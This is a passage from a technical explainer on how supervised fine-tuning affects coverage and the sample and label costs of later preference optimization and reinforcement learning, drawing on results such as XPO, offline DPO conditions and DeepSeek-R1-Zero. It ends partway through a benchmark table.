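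| | Follows each rule half the time | Follows the common rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the demonstrator | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Share of responses underweighted by a factor of 4 or more | 0% | 10% |
| Chance that one sample matches the demonstrator | 50% | 82% |
| Chance that at least one of eight samples does | 99.6% | 95.7% |

Training with cross-entropy, the usual SFT loss, moves the model toward the right-hand column. That model is better for someone who wants one answer, but worse for generating eight candidates for preference optimization to compare.

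If another model wrote the demonstrations and its token probabilities are available, developers can estimate KL and coverage directly. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. A checkpoint's deficit against a rival is the number of held-out demonstrations to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose largest deficit is smallest. In the graph experiment, the winner was better for repeated sampling than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

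### Behavior that the demonstrators rarely show

A behavior that appears in 1% of a demonstrator's responses has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random set of 100. It takes 299 random demonstrations to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If a developer wants the behavior and can recognize it, deliberately collecting examples takes much less work than enlarging a random sample.

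A model that successfully imitates its demonstrations shows a behavior about as often as they do, so a behavior that is rare in the data stays rare in the model's samples. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply a list of values, each either 1 or −1. Some demonstrations worked through the product one value at a time, while the rest gave only the answer. When 25% of the demonstrations included the steps, the trained model also wrote out the steps in about 25% of its samples, and those samples were correct. Its short answers were no better than guesses, so its overall accuracy was about 62.5%.

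Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, did not reveal the model's coverage. When fewer than about a third of the demonstrations showed worked solutions, greedy decoding produced short guesses that were right about 50% of the time. A developer who tested the model only this way would conclude that it had learned nothing, even though a quarter of its ordinary samples contained a correct worked solution.

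The short demonstrations were also all correct, but the model had not learned to reproduce them after 12.8 million training sequences. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data rather than the model's size, because even a shallow transformer can represent the calculation. The failure did little harm to coverage here because there were only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. With a million possible answers, the same failure would leave the correct one with almost no coverage.

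### Behavior that no demonstration shows

Removing a behavior from the demonstrations can make it disappear from the model's samples. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma, an open 4-billion-parameter medical language model, on simulated patients. The model had to request findings one at a time and then choose an action, such as admission or emergency treatment. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk case from the demonstrations, the fine-tuned model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of those cases, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of samples.

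The untuned model had reached a near-optimal result on one of two high-risk patients in a smaller test. This suggests that the demonstrations removed a behavior the model already had, much as undemonstrated responses lose probability in the counting model. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few patients and only one training run for each condition.

The model trained with 30% of the high-risk cases covered good responses to emergencies but did not produce them reliably. For every high-risk patient, at least one of 12 samples was near-optimal, but the average score on these patients was −0.285, compared with 0.337 across all patients. Only 14 of the 200 test patients were high-risk, so their low scores had little effect on the overall average. Poor coverage of emergencies could have just as little effect on the coverage profile, so a developer who cares about emergencies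 has to measure coverage on them separately.

### Demonstrators that the model cannot reproduce

Realizability is unlikely to hold exactly for human demonstrators, who may look things up or draw on experience that the model lacks. Without realizability, maximum likelihood can select a model with worse coverage, and more data doesn't help. Chen and colleagues prove this with a choice between two imperfect models.

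In a numerical version, every prompt has two equally common correct responses. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 30% and 70% on ordinary prompts, which make up 99% of the total, and 50% each on the rest. It never underweights either response by more than a factor of 1.7, and its average KL divergence is 0.086. Model 2 matches the demonstrators exactly on ordinary prompts, but on the other 1% it gives one of the correct responses a probability of only 0.05%. Its average KL divergence is 0.031, so with enough data maximum likelihood will choose it, even though it underweights 0.5% of the demonstrators' responses by a factor of 1,000. The tournament, whose guarantee doesn't require realizability, would choose Model 1.

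Response length matters in this setting too. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the learned model's error with that of the best model in the class. Under next-token prediction, the ratio between the two errors can grow with response length. They show that a more robust version of next-token prediction can limit the ratio to roughly the response length, but that no next-token objective can do better in general. Other methods could in principle keep the ratio constant, so the limit comes from the training objective rather than the demonstrations.

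### Prompts unlike those demonstrated

Chen and colleagues also assume that the prompts in later training come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. They note that relaxing this assumption adds a factor for the mismatch between the two distributions. If no kind of prompt becomes more than 20 times as common, the uncovered share can grow at most 20-fold. An uncovered share of 0.5% could become 10% if the prompts the model handles badly are the ones that become more common. For prompts of a kind that never appeared in the demonstrations, the factor is infinite. Any coverage there has to come from pretraining or generalization, which the theorem doesn't describe.

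Generalization may depend on how varied the demonstrated answers are. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyzes a shallow model after a single training step. Each training question has K correct answers, but only one of them is correct for each new prompt. Reinforcement learning on the training questions gives all K answers nearly equal probability, and the error on new prompts is then at most of order 1/K³, whichever of the K answers are correct for them. Imitation does not even out the probabilities in this way. If the demonstrators almost always gave the same correct answer, a model that copies them can score perfectly on the training questions while giving very little probability to the correct answer for a new prompt.

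## What preference learning gains from better coverage

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model, and this divergence limits how far the ideal optimized policy can fall below the demonstrators in reward. For a real learner, coverage also affects how many responses people must label and how many the model must generate, and these two numbers can differ enormously.

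### A guarantee for the ideal optimized policy

By definition, no policy has a higher penalized reward than π*. That includes the expert who wrote the demonstrations, treated as a policy:

E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_expert[r] − β·KL(expert‖π_ref).

The divergence on the left is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the left side larger:

E_π*[r] ≥ E_expert[r] − β·KL(expert‖π_ref).

For example, if the KL divergence from the expert to the reference is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the ideal optimized policy's average reward is at most 0.05 below the expert's.

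In the worked example, the target response has reward 1 and β is 0.1. If the expert always gives the target, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the target's probability under the reference. The stronger reference gives the target a probability of 0.01, so the divergence is 4.6 and the guaranteed reward is 0.54. The actual reward of π* is 0.996. For the weaker reference, the guaranteed reward is −0.38, which is useless because no reward in the example is below zero.

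Nearly all the looseness comes from the term dropped in the last step. For the stronger reference, this term is about 0.46, almost exactly the gap between 0.54 and 0.996. The guarantee also requires far more coverage than the optimizer needs. It ensures a reward of 0.9 only if the reference gives the target a probability of at least 37%, but a probability of 0.04% is enough for π* to reach 0.9.

The derivation holds for any policy used as the expert, which helps when the demonstrators are often wrong. The demonstrators in the earlier example answer each prompt correctly 10% of the time. If the reference copies them exactly and they serve as the expert, the formula guarantees a reward of only 0.1. The policy that gives only their correct answers has a reward of 1 and a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, from the reference, so using it as the expert raises the guarantee to 0.77. Preference optimization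 can therefore do much better than the demonstrators if their better answers receive higher rewards.

All this assumes that the optimizer knows the true reward and reaches the exact optimum. A real learner has to sample good responses before anyone can label them.

### Coverage and the number of labels

Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, which here means the penalized reward of π* minus that of the policy the learner produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a problem with one prompt and two responses on which online DPO has high regret for a long time. Online DPO repeatedly samples a pair of responses from the current policy, collects a label and refits the policy. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy that gives the better response so rarely that online DPO may well miss it. With a probability that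 does not shrink as β does, its regret stays at 1/8 or more for at least

½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01, but only 6 when β is 0.05.

Foster and colleagues call it passive exploration to sample from the current policy with nothing to encourage new kinds of response. They restate the result as a lower bound on the number of reward queries, meaning requests for the reward of a particular response. Up to constant factors, online DPO needs at least

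min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

of them. With π* as the target policy, this is always C_cov itself, or about 21,600 for the weaker reference in the worked example and 100 for the stronger. The bound describes the hardest problems with a given coefficient, so a learner may need far fewer queries where ordinary responses provide information about the good one.

Xie and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid this cost in labels by exploring deliberately. Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference. It then adds a term to the DPO loss:

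α · Σ log π(y), summed over the responses drawn from the reference.

Minimizing this term shifts probability from responses the reference model readily produces to those it rarely produces. Any good ones among these rarer responses are new discoveries for the learner, and the labels on bad ones correct the policy.

The number of labels XPO needs depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every policy in the class, regardless of how well the reference model covers them. In the two-response problem, coverability is at most 2, because a distribution can give each response probability 1/2. XPO therefore needs only a moderate number of labels there, even when β is very small. In a small experiment, XPO matched several variants of DPO with significantly less preference data.

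### Coverage and the number of samples

XPO's guarantee assumes that its loss can be minimized exactly. The exploration term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect minimization to become harder as β shrinks. Foster and colleagues prove that the computational difficulty is not specific to XPO.

They consider algorithms that learn about responses by sampling them. An algorithm may sample from the reference or from any linear softmax policy, which multiplies the reference's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of d features. It sees the features of a response only after drawing it. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that works on every such problem, with rewards that differ by at most 1, must do one of two things. Either it queries the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is out of the question for text, or it draws at least

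min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C_cov}

samples, up to a constant factor.

The proof uses a problem with a single good response, which the algorithm doesn't know in advance. The algorithm can search for weights that make this response likely, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with d. Otherwise it has to sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov draws. Exploring deliberately doesn't help, because the algorithm can't request a label for a response it has never generated.

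The theorem is weak when β is large relative to the range of rewards. At β = 0.1 the formula never exceeds about 150 samples, however poor the coverage, but at β = 0.05 it can reach about 22,000. The theorem is most informative about training runs that let the policy move far from the reference.

Foster and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few reward labels, and the number of responses it samples grows only polynomially with C_cov. It generates many responses from the reference model but requests labels only for those whose features differ enough from the ones already labeled, so generating more responses improves coverage without requiring more labels. After training, producing one response from the finished policy can still take roughly C_cov samples from the reference. Methods that change only the training objective, such as XPO, cannot combine few labels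 with a running time polynomial in C_cov.

Poor coverage can therefore increase the computation needed even where it does not increase the feedback needed. Demonstrations can reduce both because an expert who writes a good answer has already done the search. The lower bound doesn't apply to finding that answer, since it comes from the expert and not from sampling the model. Fine-tuning on such answers can then make them common enough for ordinary sampling to find, with no exploration term in the loss.

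### A starting cost or a recurring one

Kim and colleagues note that the lower bound for online DPO doesn't describe how quickly a learner improves once it has started to find good responses. They analyze a version of online DPO in which each batch of comparisons comes from the latest policy. If the number of comparisons in a batch exceeds roughly their feature-based coverage constant, the updated policy is close enough to π* that its samples cover π* better. This makes the next batch more informative, so the policy improves faster.

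An online learner needs about C·ln(1/ε) comparisons in total to reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters. A learner restricted to pairs from the initial policy needs about C/ε² in the worst case. When ε is 0.01, these totals are about 4.6C and 10,000C. Both are proportional to C, so a better initial policy helps either learner, but the extra comparisons required by poor coverage increase much faster for the offline learner as ε shrinks.

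Zhao and colleagues achieve something similar with only two batches. The learner labels responses from the reference, fits a reward model, and computes the policy that would be optimal if this model were correct. It then labels responses from that intermediate policy and refits the reward model on both batches. Leaving out factors that the two batches share, their sizes are

D²/β² and 1/(βε),

where ε is the allowed regret and D² is the data-coverage constant.

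The first batch only has to estimate every reward to within β. An error of that size changes the optimized policy's probabilities by a bounded factor, so the intermediate policy covers the final one to within a factor of e⁴, or about 55, however poorly the reference covered it. With β at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, the second batch has size 1,000. For the two values of D² in the earlier comparison of reward functions, 8 and a million, the first batch has size 800 and 100 million. The first batch's size depends on D² but not on ε, so a developer who wants ten times the accuracy only has to enlarge the second batch.

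This additive result depends on measuring coverage by D². Under a condition that limits probability ratios to at most C, Zhao and colleagues prove only a sample bound proportional to C/(βε), in which poor coverage multiplies the number of samples needed to reach any given accuracy. They leave open whether a better analysis could make the dependence additive there too.

Exploration may also be unnecessary when the penalty is strong. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a learner that uses its current reward estimate without an exploration bonus. In each round, it compares a response from the policy that is optimal for this estimate with one from the reference. Its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds because, for rewards between 0 and 1, every possible π* gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times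 its reference probability. Samples from the reference therefore provide some information about every candidate.

The regret bound for greedy sampling contains a factor of exp(1/β), so the result is consistent with the exponential lower bound for online DPO. The factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and more than 10⁴³ when β is 0.01. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus. These simulations provide no evidence about small values of β, where exploration should matter most.

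### The stronger condition for offline DPO

Offline DPO never samples from the policy it is training, so the policy can end up giving probability to responses that are missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an example of three responses, where the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reward implied by the DPO policy, β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, is too low by 0.01 for both of the first two responses. Each then gets exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability. The remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to the third response, which no comparison included.

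The policy fits the data almost perfectly, yet its KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its penalized reward is minus infinity. If the reference were a language model, it would give the third response a tiny probability instead of zero, so the penalty would be finite. But the comparisons would still not correct the misplaced 9.5%.

Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage to rule out such failures. Global coverage means that no policy can give a response more than C_glo times its probability under the reference. Because a policy could give any single response with probability 1, the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Under this condition, DPO's regret is at most proportional to C_glo times the root-mean-square error of its implicit reward on the reference's responses.

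RLHF with a separate reward model and on-policy sampling needs only local coverage, which means the reference model has to cover only the policies within a fixed KL divergence of it. If the learned reward never exceeds R′ in absolute value, that divergence is 2R′/β, because the KL penalty with coefficient β keeps the optimized policy within it.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't by itself limit the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's. A policy with a divergence of about 1 can give one response a probability of 10%, roughly 22,000 times its probability under the reference, so local coverage is an additional assumption. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about the ratio but still relies on local coverage.

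Demonstrations can improve coverage of the target while making global coverage worse. In the earlier counting model, 100 demonstrations made one response far easier to sample but lowered the probability of every other response, so C_glo rose from 1,000 to 1,100. Song and colleagues' guarantee for offline DPO would be slightly weaker after this training, so their theorem gives no general reason to expect SFT to help offline DPO.

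One remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from unlabeled samples of the current policy. These samples helped on the Reddit summarization task. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 instead of 69.

### Regret against a moving standard

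Most of these guarantees concern regret relative to π*, which depends on the reference. Fine-tuning the reference on demonstrations therefore changes π* as well as the learner's starting point, so lower regret afterwards does not necessarily mean higher reward. The two references in the worked example show how large this effect can be.

| | Reference gives the target 0.000001 | Reference gives the target 0.01 |
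|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the reference | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Regret if training leaves the reference unchanged | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Average reward of π* | 0.02 | 0.996 |

Suppose that demonstrations raise the target's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01. The reference's reward is then 10,000 times higher, but its regret also rises, from 0.002 to 0.53, because much more is now achievable. Suppose instead that the demonstrations omit the target and reduce its probability from 0.01 to 0.000001. A learner that left the reference unchanged would then have almost no regret, but also almost no reward. So even if SFT lets a learner reach a small regret with fewer comparisons, that alone does not show that SFT was useful.

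One response to this objection is to make β very small. Xie and colleagues note that a bound on penalized reward then becomes a bound on plain reward, because the penalty hardly matters. XPO's bound on the number of labels remains useful because it has no factor of exp(1/β), whereas the bound Wu and colleagues prove for greedy sampling becomes useless. But the amount of sampling needed goes back up, because C_cov for the weaker reference rises from about 21,600 toward a million as β shrinks.

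Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a policy's plain reward with the highest reward any policy could achieve. They prove that some algorithms can get close to this reward, and that the number of samples and gradient steps needed depends on the initial model's response coverage. Other algorithms can lose that coverage during training.

The guarantee for the ideal policy offers another way to keep the standard fixed. A learner's penalized reward is that of π* minus its regret, and π* does at least as well as the expert. The learner's plain reward is therefore at least

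E_expert[r] − β·KL(expert‖π_ref) − regret.

Changing the reference does not change the expert, so SFT improves this guarantee only if it lowers the sum of the last two terms. In the lost-target case, the regret of doing nothing is only 0.002 but the KL term is 1.38, so the sum shows a loss that we would miss by looking at regret alone.

### A guarantee for the whole pipeline

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* applies this reasoning to a simplified version of the usual pipeline:

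1. Fit a clone to N^E expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample N^RM pairs of responses from the clone and collect a preference for each pair.
3. Fit a reward model to these preferences by maximum likelihood.
4. Optimize a policy against the reward model, with a KL penalty toward the clone.

The clone generates the responses that are compared, and the penalty keeps the final policy close to the clone. Because the policy stays near the source of its training data, the method, unlike some offline methods, doesn't have to lower its reward estimates for unfamiliar responses.

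If the reward is known exactly, the final policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most

ε_E + ε_RL + λ·ε_KL².

Here ε_E is how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy, ε_RL is the regret left by the optimizer, λ is the penalty weight (written β elsewhere), and ε_KL² is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the expert to the clone. If the expert's shortfall is 0.02, the regret is 0.03, the divergence bound is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the final policy falls short by at most 0.10. This is the previous guarantee with the expert's shortfall added, so that the final policy is compared with the best possible one.

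More demonstrations bring the clone closer to the expert, which makes a stronger penalty affordable. Setting λ to ε_RL/ε_KL² keeps the penalty term equal to the regret. A stronger penalty also makes optimization easier, because the number of episodes the optimizer needs is proportional to 1/(λε), where ε is now the allowed shortfall. As the behavior-cloning bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N^E, λ can grow in proportion to N^E·ε. The number of episodes is therefore proportional to

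1/(N^E·ε²).

Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the number of episodes, while halving the allowed shortfall quadruples it.

This rate doesn't translate directly into a number of samples for a language model. The learner uses the episodes to estimate how its actions change the state of its environment, but with text this is already known, because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. The error decomposition applies more directly to language models because it doesn't depend on how the optimizer reached its regret.

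When the reward has to be learned from comparisons, the theorem also requires minimum amounts of data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

N^E ≥ H²·D̃/ε and N^RM ≥ ζ·D̃/ε.

H is the number of steps in a response. D̃ is the number of states times the number of actions, or the number of features in the linear version. ζ is one over the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ζ is about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. When one response is so much better that people almost always choose it, their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

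The theorem also assumes that the expert's reward is within ε/15 of the best possible, but guarantees only that the final policy's reward is within ε. It therefore shows how preferences can recover what imitation loses, but it doesn't show that a model can surpass its demonstrators. This recovery is possible when the expert sometimes varies its answers and is slightly suboptimal. With the minimum number of demonstrations, imitation alone guarantees only a shortfall of order √ε, and the preference stage reduces this bound to ε. If ε is 0.01, the bound falls from about 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

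*Demonstration-Regularized RL* acknowledges that this advantage disappears when the expert is deterministic, always responding to the same situation in the same way. The required demonstrations are then already enough to bring the clone's shortfall to order ε, and further training on preferences would not improve on that. The same is true of a perfectly optimal expert if the developer uses a different imitation algorithm. The paper argues that developers can't assume in practice that their experts are deterministic or optimal. This is reasonable for a group of human writers, who answer the same prompt in different ways and with varying success, but less so when the demonstrations come from one strong model that always gives its most likely answer. If those answers are already close to the best possible, preference optimization has little to add under this theory.

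## When the demonstration stage can be skipped

Demonstrations may teach a model a behavior it would otherwise almost never produce. They may also just make a behavior more common when it already appears sometimes in the pretrained model's samples, in which case reinforcement learning might have the same effect without demonstrations.

Results after SFT can't show whether the pretrained model already solved a problem occasionally or almost never did. Suppose one pretrained model solves a problem in one attempt in a thousand and another in one attempt in a billion, and SFT raises both to 20%. Before SFT, the first model has a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the second has about one chance in a million. Measuring pass@k at large k before SFT therefore distinguishes the two cases.

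This test can overstate or understate a pretrained model's ability. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 99%, so someone has to check that the successful answers contain valid reasoning. A model may also fail only because it misinterprets the prompt. Worked examples in the prompt can then reveal the ability, but reinforcement learning will strengthen it only if it also appears under the prompt used in training.

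### Starting from a prompt

A prompt changes a model's behavior without changing its weights, so the model could already produce whatever behavior the prompt brings out. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes early systems that relied on this. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a 70-billion-parameter model with a dialogue prompt instead of fine-tuning it on demonstrations. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed context distillation, which trains a model to give responses the same probabilities without the prompt as it gave them with the prompt. The trained model performed about as well as the prompted one and left the whole context free for other text. Anthropic used the method again in 2022.

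Context distillation is a form of supervised training, but the model is trained to match its own prompted behavior, so nobody has to write answers. It is less clear whether a prompt is as good a starting point as demonstrations. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that Glaese and colleagues did not compare the two.

The superficial alignment hypothesis came from LIMA, a 2023 model fine-tuned on a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This supports using few demonstrations more than it supports using none. WebGPT's browser commands were also only a format, but the pretrained model could not complete any task without learning them.

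### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

The best-known case for skipping the stage comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model explored. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and automatic rules rewarded correct answers and use of the layout described in a short template. Their algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others for the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 answers are equally bad.

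Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the model had started with a 15.6% chance of solving each training question, 93% of the groups of 16 answers would have contained a correct one. The true share would be lower for a mix of easy and hard questions with the same average, but correct answers were clearly not very rare even at the start.

Pretraining may also have supplied a kind of demonstration. The developers did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates. That model came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have learned from its outputs. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

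The developers had earlier tried reinforcement learning alone on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. They attribute this failure to the models' small size. But Qwen2-Math has only 7 billion parameters, which suggests that pretraining data also matters.

Even where reinforcement learning works alone, demonstrations from a stronger model can work better. A pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A Qwen model of the same size scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning.

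### How much pretraining is enough

To find out when reinforcement learning starts to work, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They saved checkpoints along the way and trained each one further on mathematical problems in several ways:

- reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO with 32 answers per question and a reward for the correct final answer, plus a small credit for format;
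- SFT on one written solution per question;
- the same SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions;
- SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per question, with and without reinforcement learning afterwards.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. The prompt included eight worked examples when the checkpoint was tested before reinforcement learning, and none after. For checkpoints pretrained on at least 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone had higher pass@1 accuracy than SFT with one solution per question, and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It matched both at pass@8 and pass@32.

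Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, whether a run succeeded depended on the random seed. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out questions stalled at 10%, which the model could earn for format alone, and pass@32 got worse. The 18% figure comes from a successful run, so a developer who tried this once might have seen no benefit.

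Reinforcement learning alone also scored below the full sequence at every checkpoint on MATH, a set of competition problems. Bansal and colleagues first tried to close the gap with a larger model of 4 billion parameters. It scored higher before and after training, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did, and the gap remained. They then added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining, which narrowed the gap and brought reinforcement learning alone level with SFT alone. This fits the success of Qwen2-Math-7B.

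The number of demonstrations also matters. With all 23 solutions per question, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone at pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning was best at pass@1. The varied demonstrations evidently gave the model ways to reach the answer that its own sampling had not found. The evidence for skipping SFT is therefore strongest when the alternative is SFT on a single solution per question.

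Keeping the stage also has drawbacks. SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning alone left them almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning also raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a pretrained checkpoint, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially, so the full sequence didn't necessarily end with worse coverage. Bansal and colleagues also averaged an SFT update and a reinforcement-learning update at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe using one solution per question and preserved the general scores, but its pass@1 was lower than that of SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

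They suggest measuring pass@k before training to predict whether reinforcement learning will work, since this takes little compute and checkpoints with higher pass@k beforehand also had higher pass@k afterwards. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the same pattern would appear if training raised every checkpoint's pass@k by the same amount. A developer deciding whether to skip SFT should therefore look at the gains as well as the final scores.

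Sampling more answers per question did not improve the final result. A separate experiment used questions that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Training with 5 answers per question eventually reached about the same accuracy as training with 64, and used less computation. A model can solve a question in a later batch that it failed in an earlier one, so the relevant number of samples is the total over the whole run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, far more than researchers draw to estimate pass@k.

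### Habits of reasoning

Factors other than a low success rate can hold a model back. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two pretrained 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

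Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check intermediate results and abandon failing attempts. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed these habits. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Solutions with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so the benefit did not come from longer answers alone.

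Demonstrations that showed the same habits but reached only wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers. They contained no correct solutions to their own puzzles, so they helped by making a way of searching more likely, which then led to correct solutions on other puzzles. A measure of how well the model covers these demonstrators would not capture this benefit, because it would reflect only how likely the model was to reproduce their wrong answers.

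The habits could also come from continued pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues rewrote mathematical web pages rich in these habits as questions with reasoning and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material. Reinforcement learning again brought Llama to about Qwen's level. The same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits, rewritten in the same format, helped little. Whether a developer can skip SFT therefore depends partly on what they count as pretraining.

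These results do not fit a rule based only on initial accuracy. The likely explanation is that Llama could solve some puzzles without much search, so reinforcement learning had successes to reinforce, but Llama seldom produced the longer searches that harder puzzles require. Pass@k would reveal this problem only if it were measured on those harder puzzles.

### Testing the coverage condition

These findings suggest that reinforcement learning can do without demonstrations when the pretrained model already produces complete successes within the run's sampling budget. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly calls SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or can't efficiently generate enough successes.

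Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this condition with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu fine-tuned three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, then gave them sequences of two to four operations to carry out. Some versions had also been trained on 100 or 300 demonstrations of such sequences. All received the same 150 reinforcement learning updates, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. The table gives pass@64 before these updates and pass@1 after them.

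| Model | No sequence demonstrations | 100 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 45.2% | 89.3% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 31.1% | 53.3% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 63.3% → 97.9% | 98.7% → 98.9% |

The two Qwen models behave as the condition predicts. They could perform both operations, but they learned nothing because they had no correct sequence to reinforce. Adding 100 demonstrations was enough for them to start learning.

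The model's coverage of the training prompts is what matters, and a small benchmark can easily miss it. Gemma was an apparent exception to the rule because it improved without having solved any of the 150 test problems, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If 0.3% of problems are solvable in this sense, a random set of 150 has a 64% chance of containing none of them. A developer would need to test about 1,000 problems to have a 95% chance of finding one.

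Testing the component skills separately can also be misleading. Qu also began with models that knew only the first operation and gave them 300 demonstrations of sequences. These models almost always failed when asked for the second operation by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly within a sequence. Their pass@64 was only 2% to 9% before reinforcement learning, which raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Models given 100 demonstrations never succeeded, either before or after reinforcement learning.

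The score immediately after SFT is also a poor guide to how many demonstrations are enough. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares four checkpoints from the same SFT run, taken after 1,000 to 4,000 steps. The gains from later reinforcement learning jumped at about 2,000 steps, although the SFT model's performance had improved only moderately. Like Qu's experiment, this one tests how models combine separate skills, so the threshold may not appear in ordinary conversation.

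### Open-ended answers

DeepSeek's developers restored the demonstration stage for DeepSeek-R1, and they say they did so mainly to improve the user's experience. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its training had concentrated on problems with checkable answers. For several thousand prompts, the developers kept correct, readable answers from R1-Zero and had them rewritten in a more natural, conversational style. The reasoning in these demonstrations therefore came from a model that had been trained without demonstrations.

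The first column below shows R1-Zero. The others follow DeepSeek-R1, whose training started again from the pretrained model. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, another language model compares the model's answers with those of a baseline model.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First demonstrations | Reasoning RL | Broader demonstrations | Final RL, with preference rewards |
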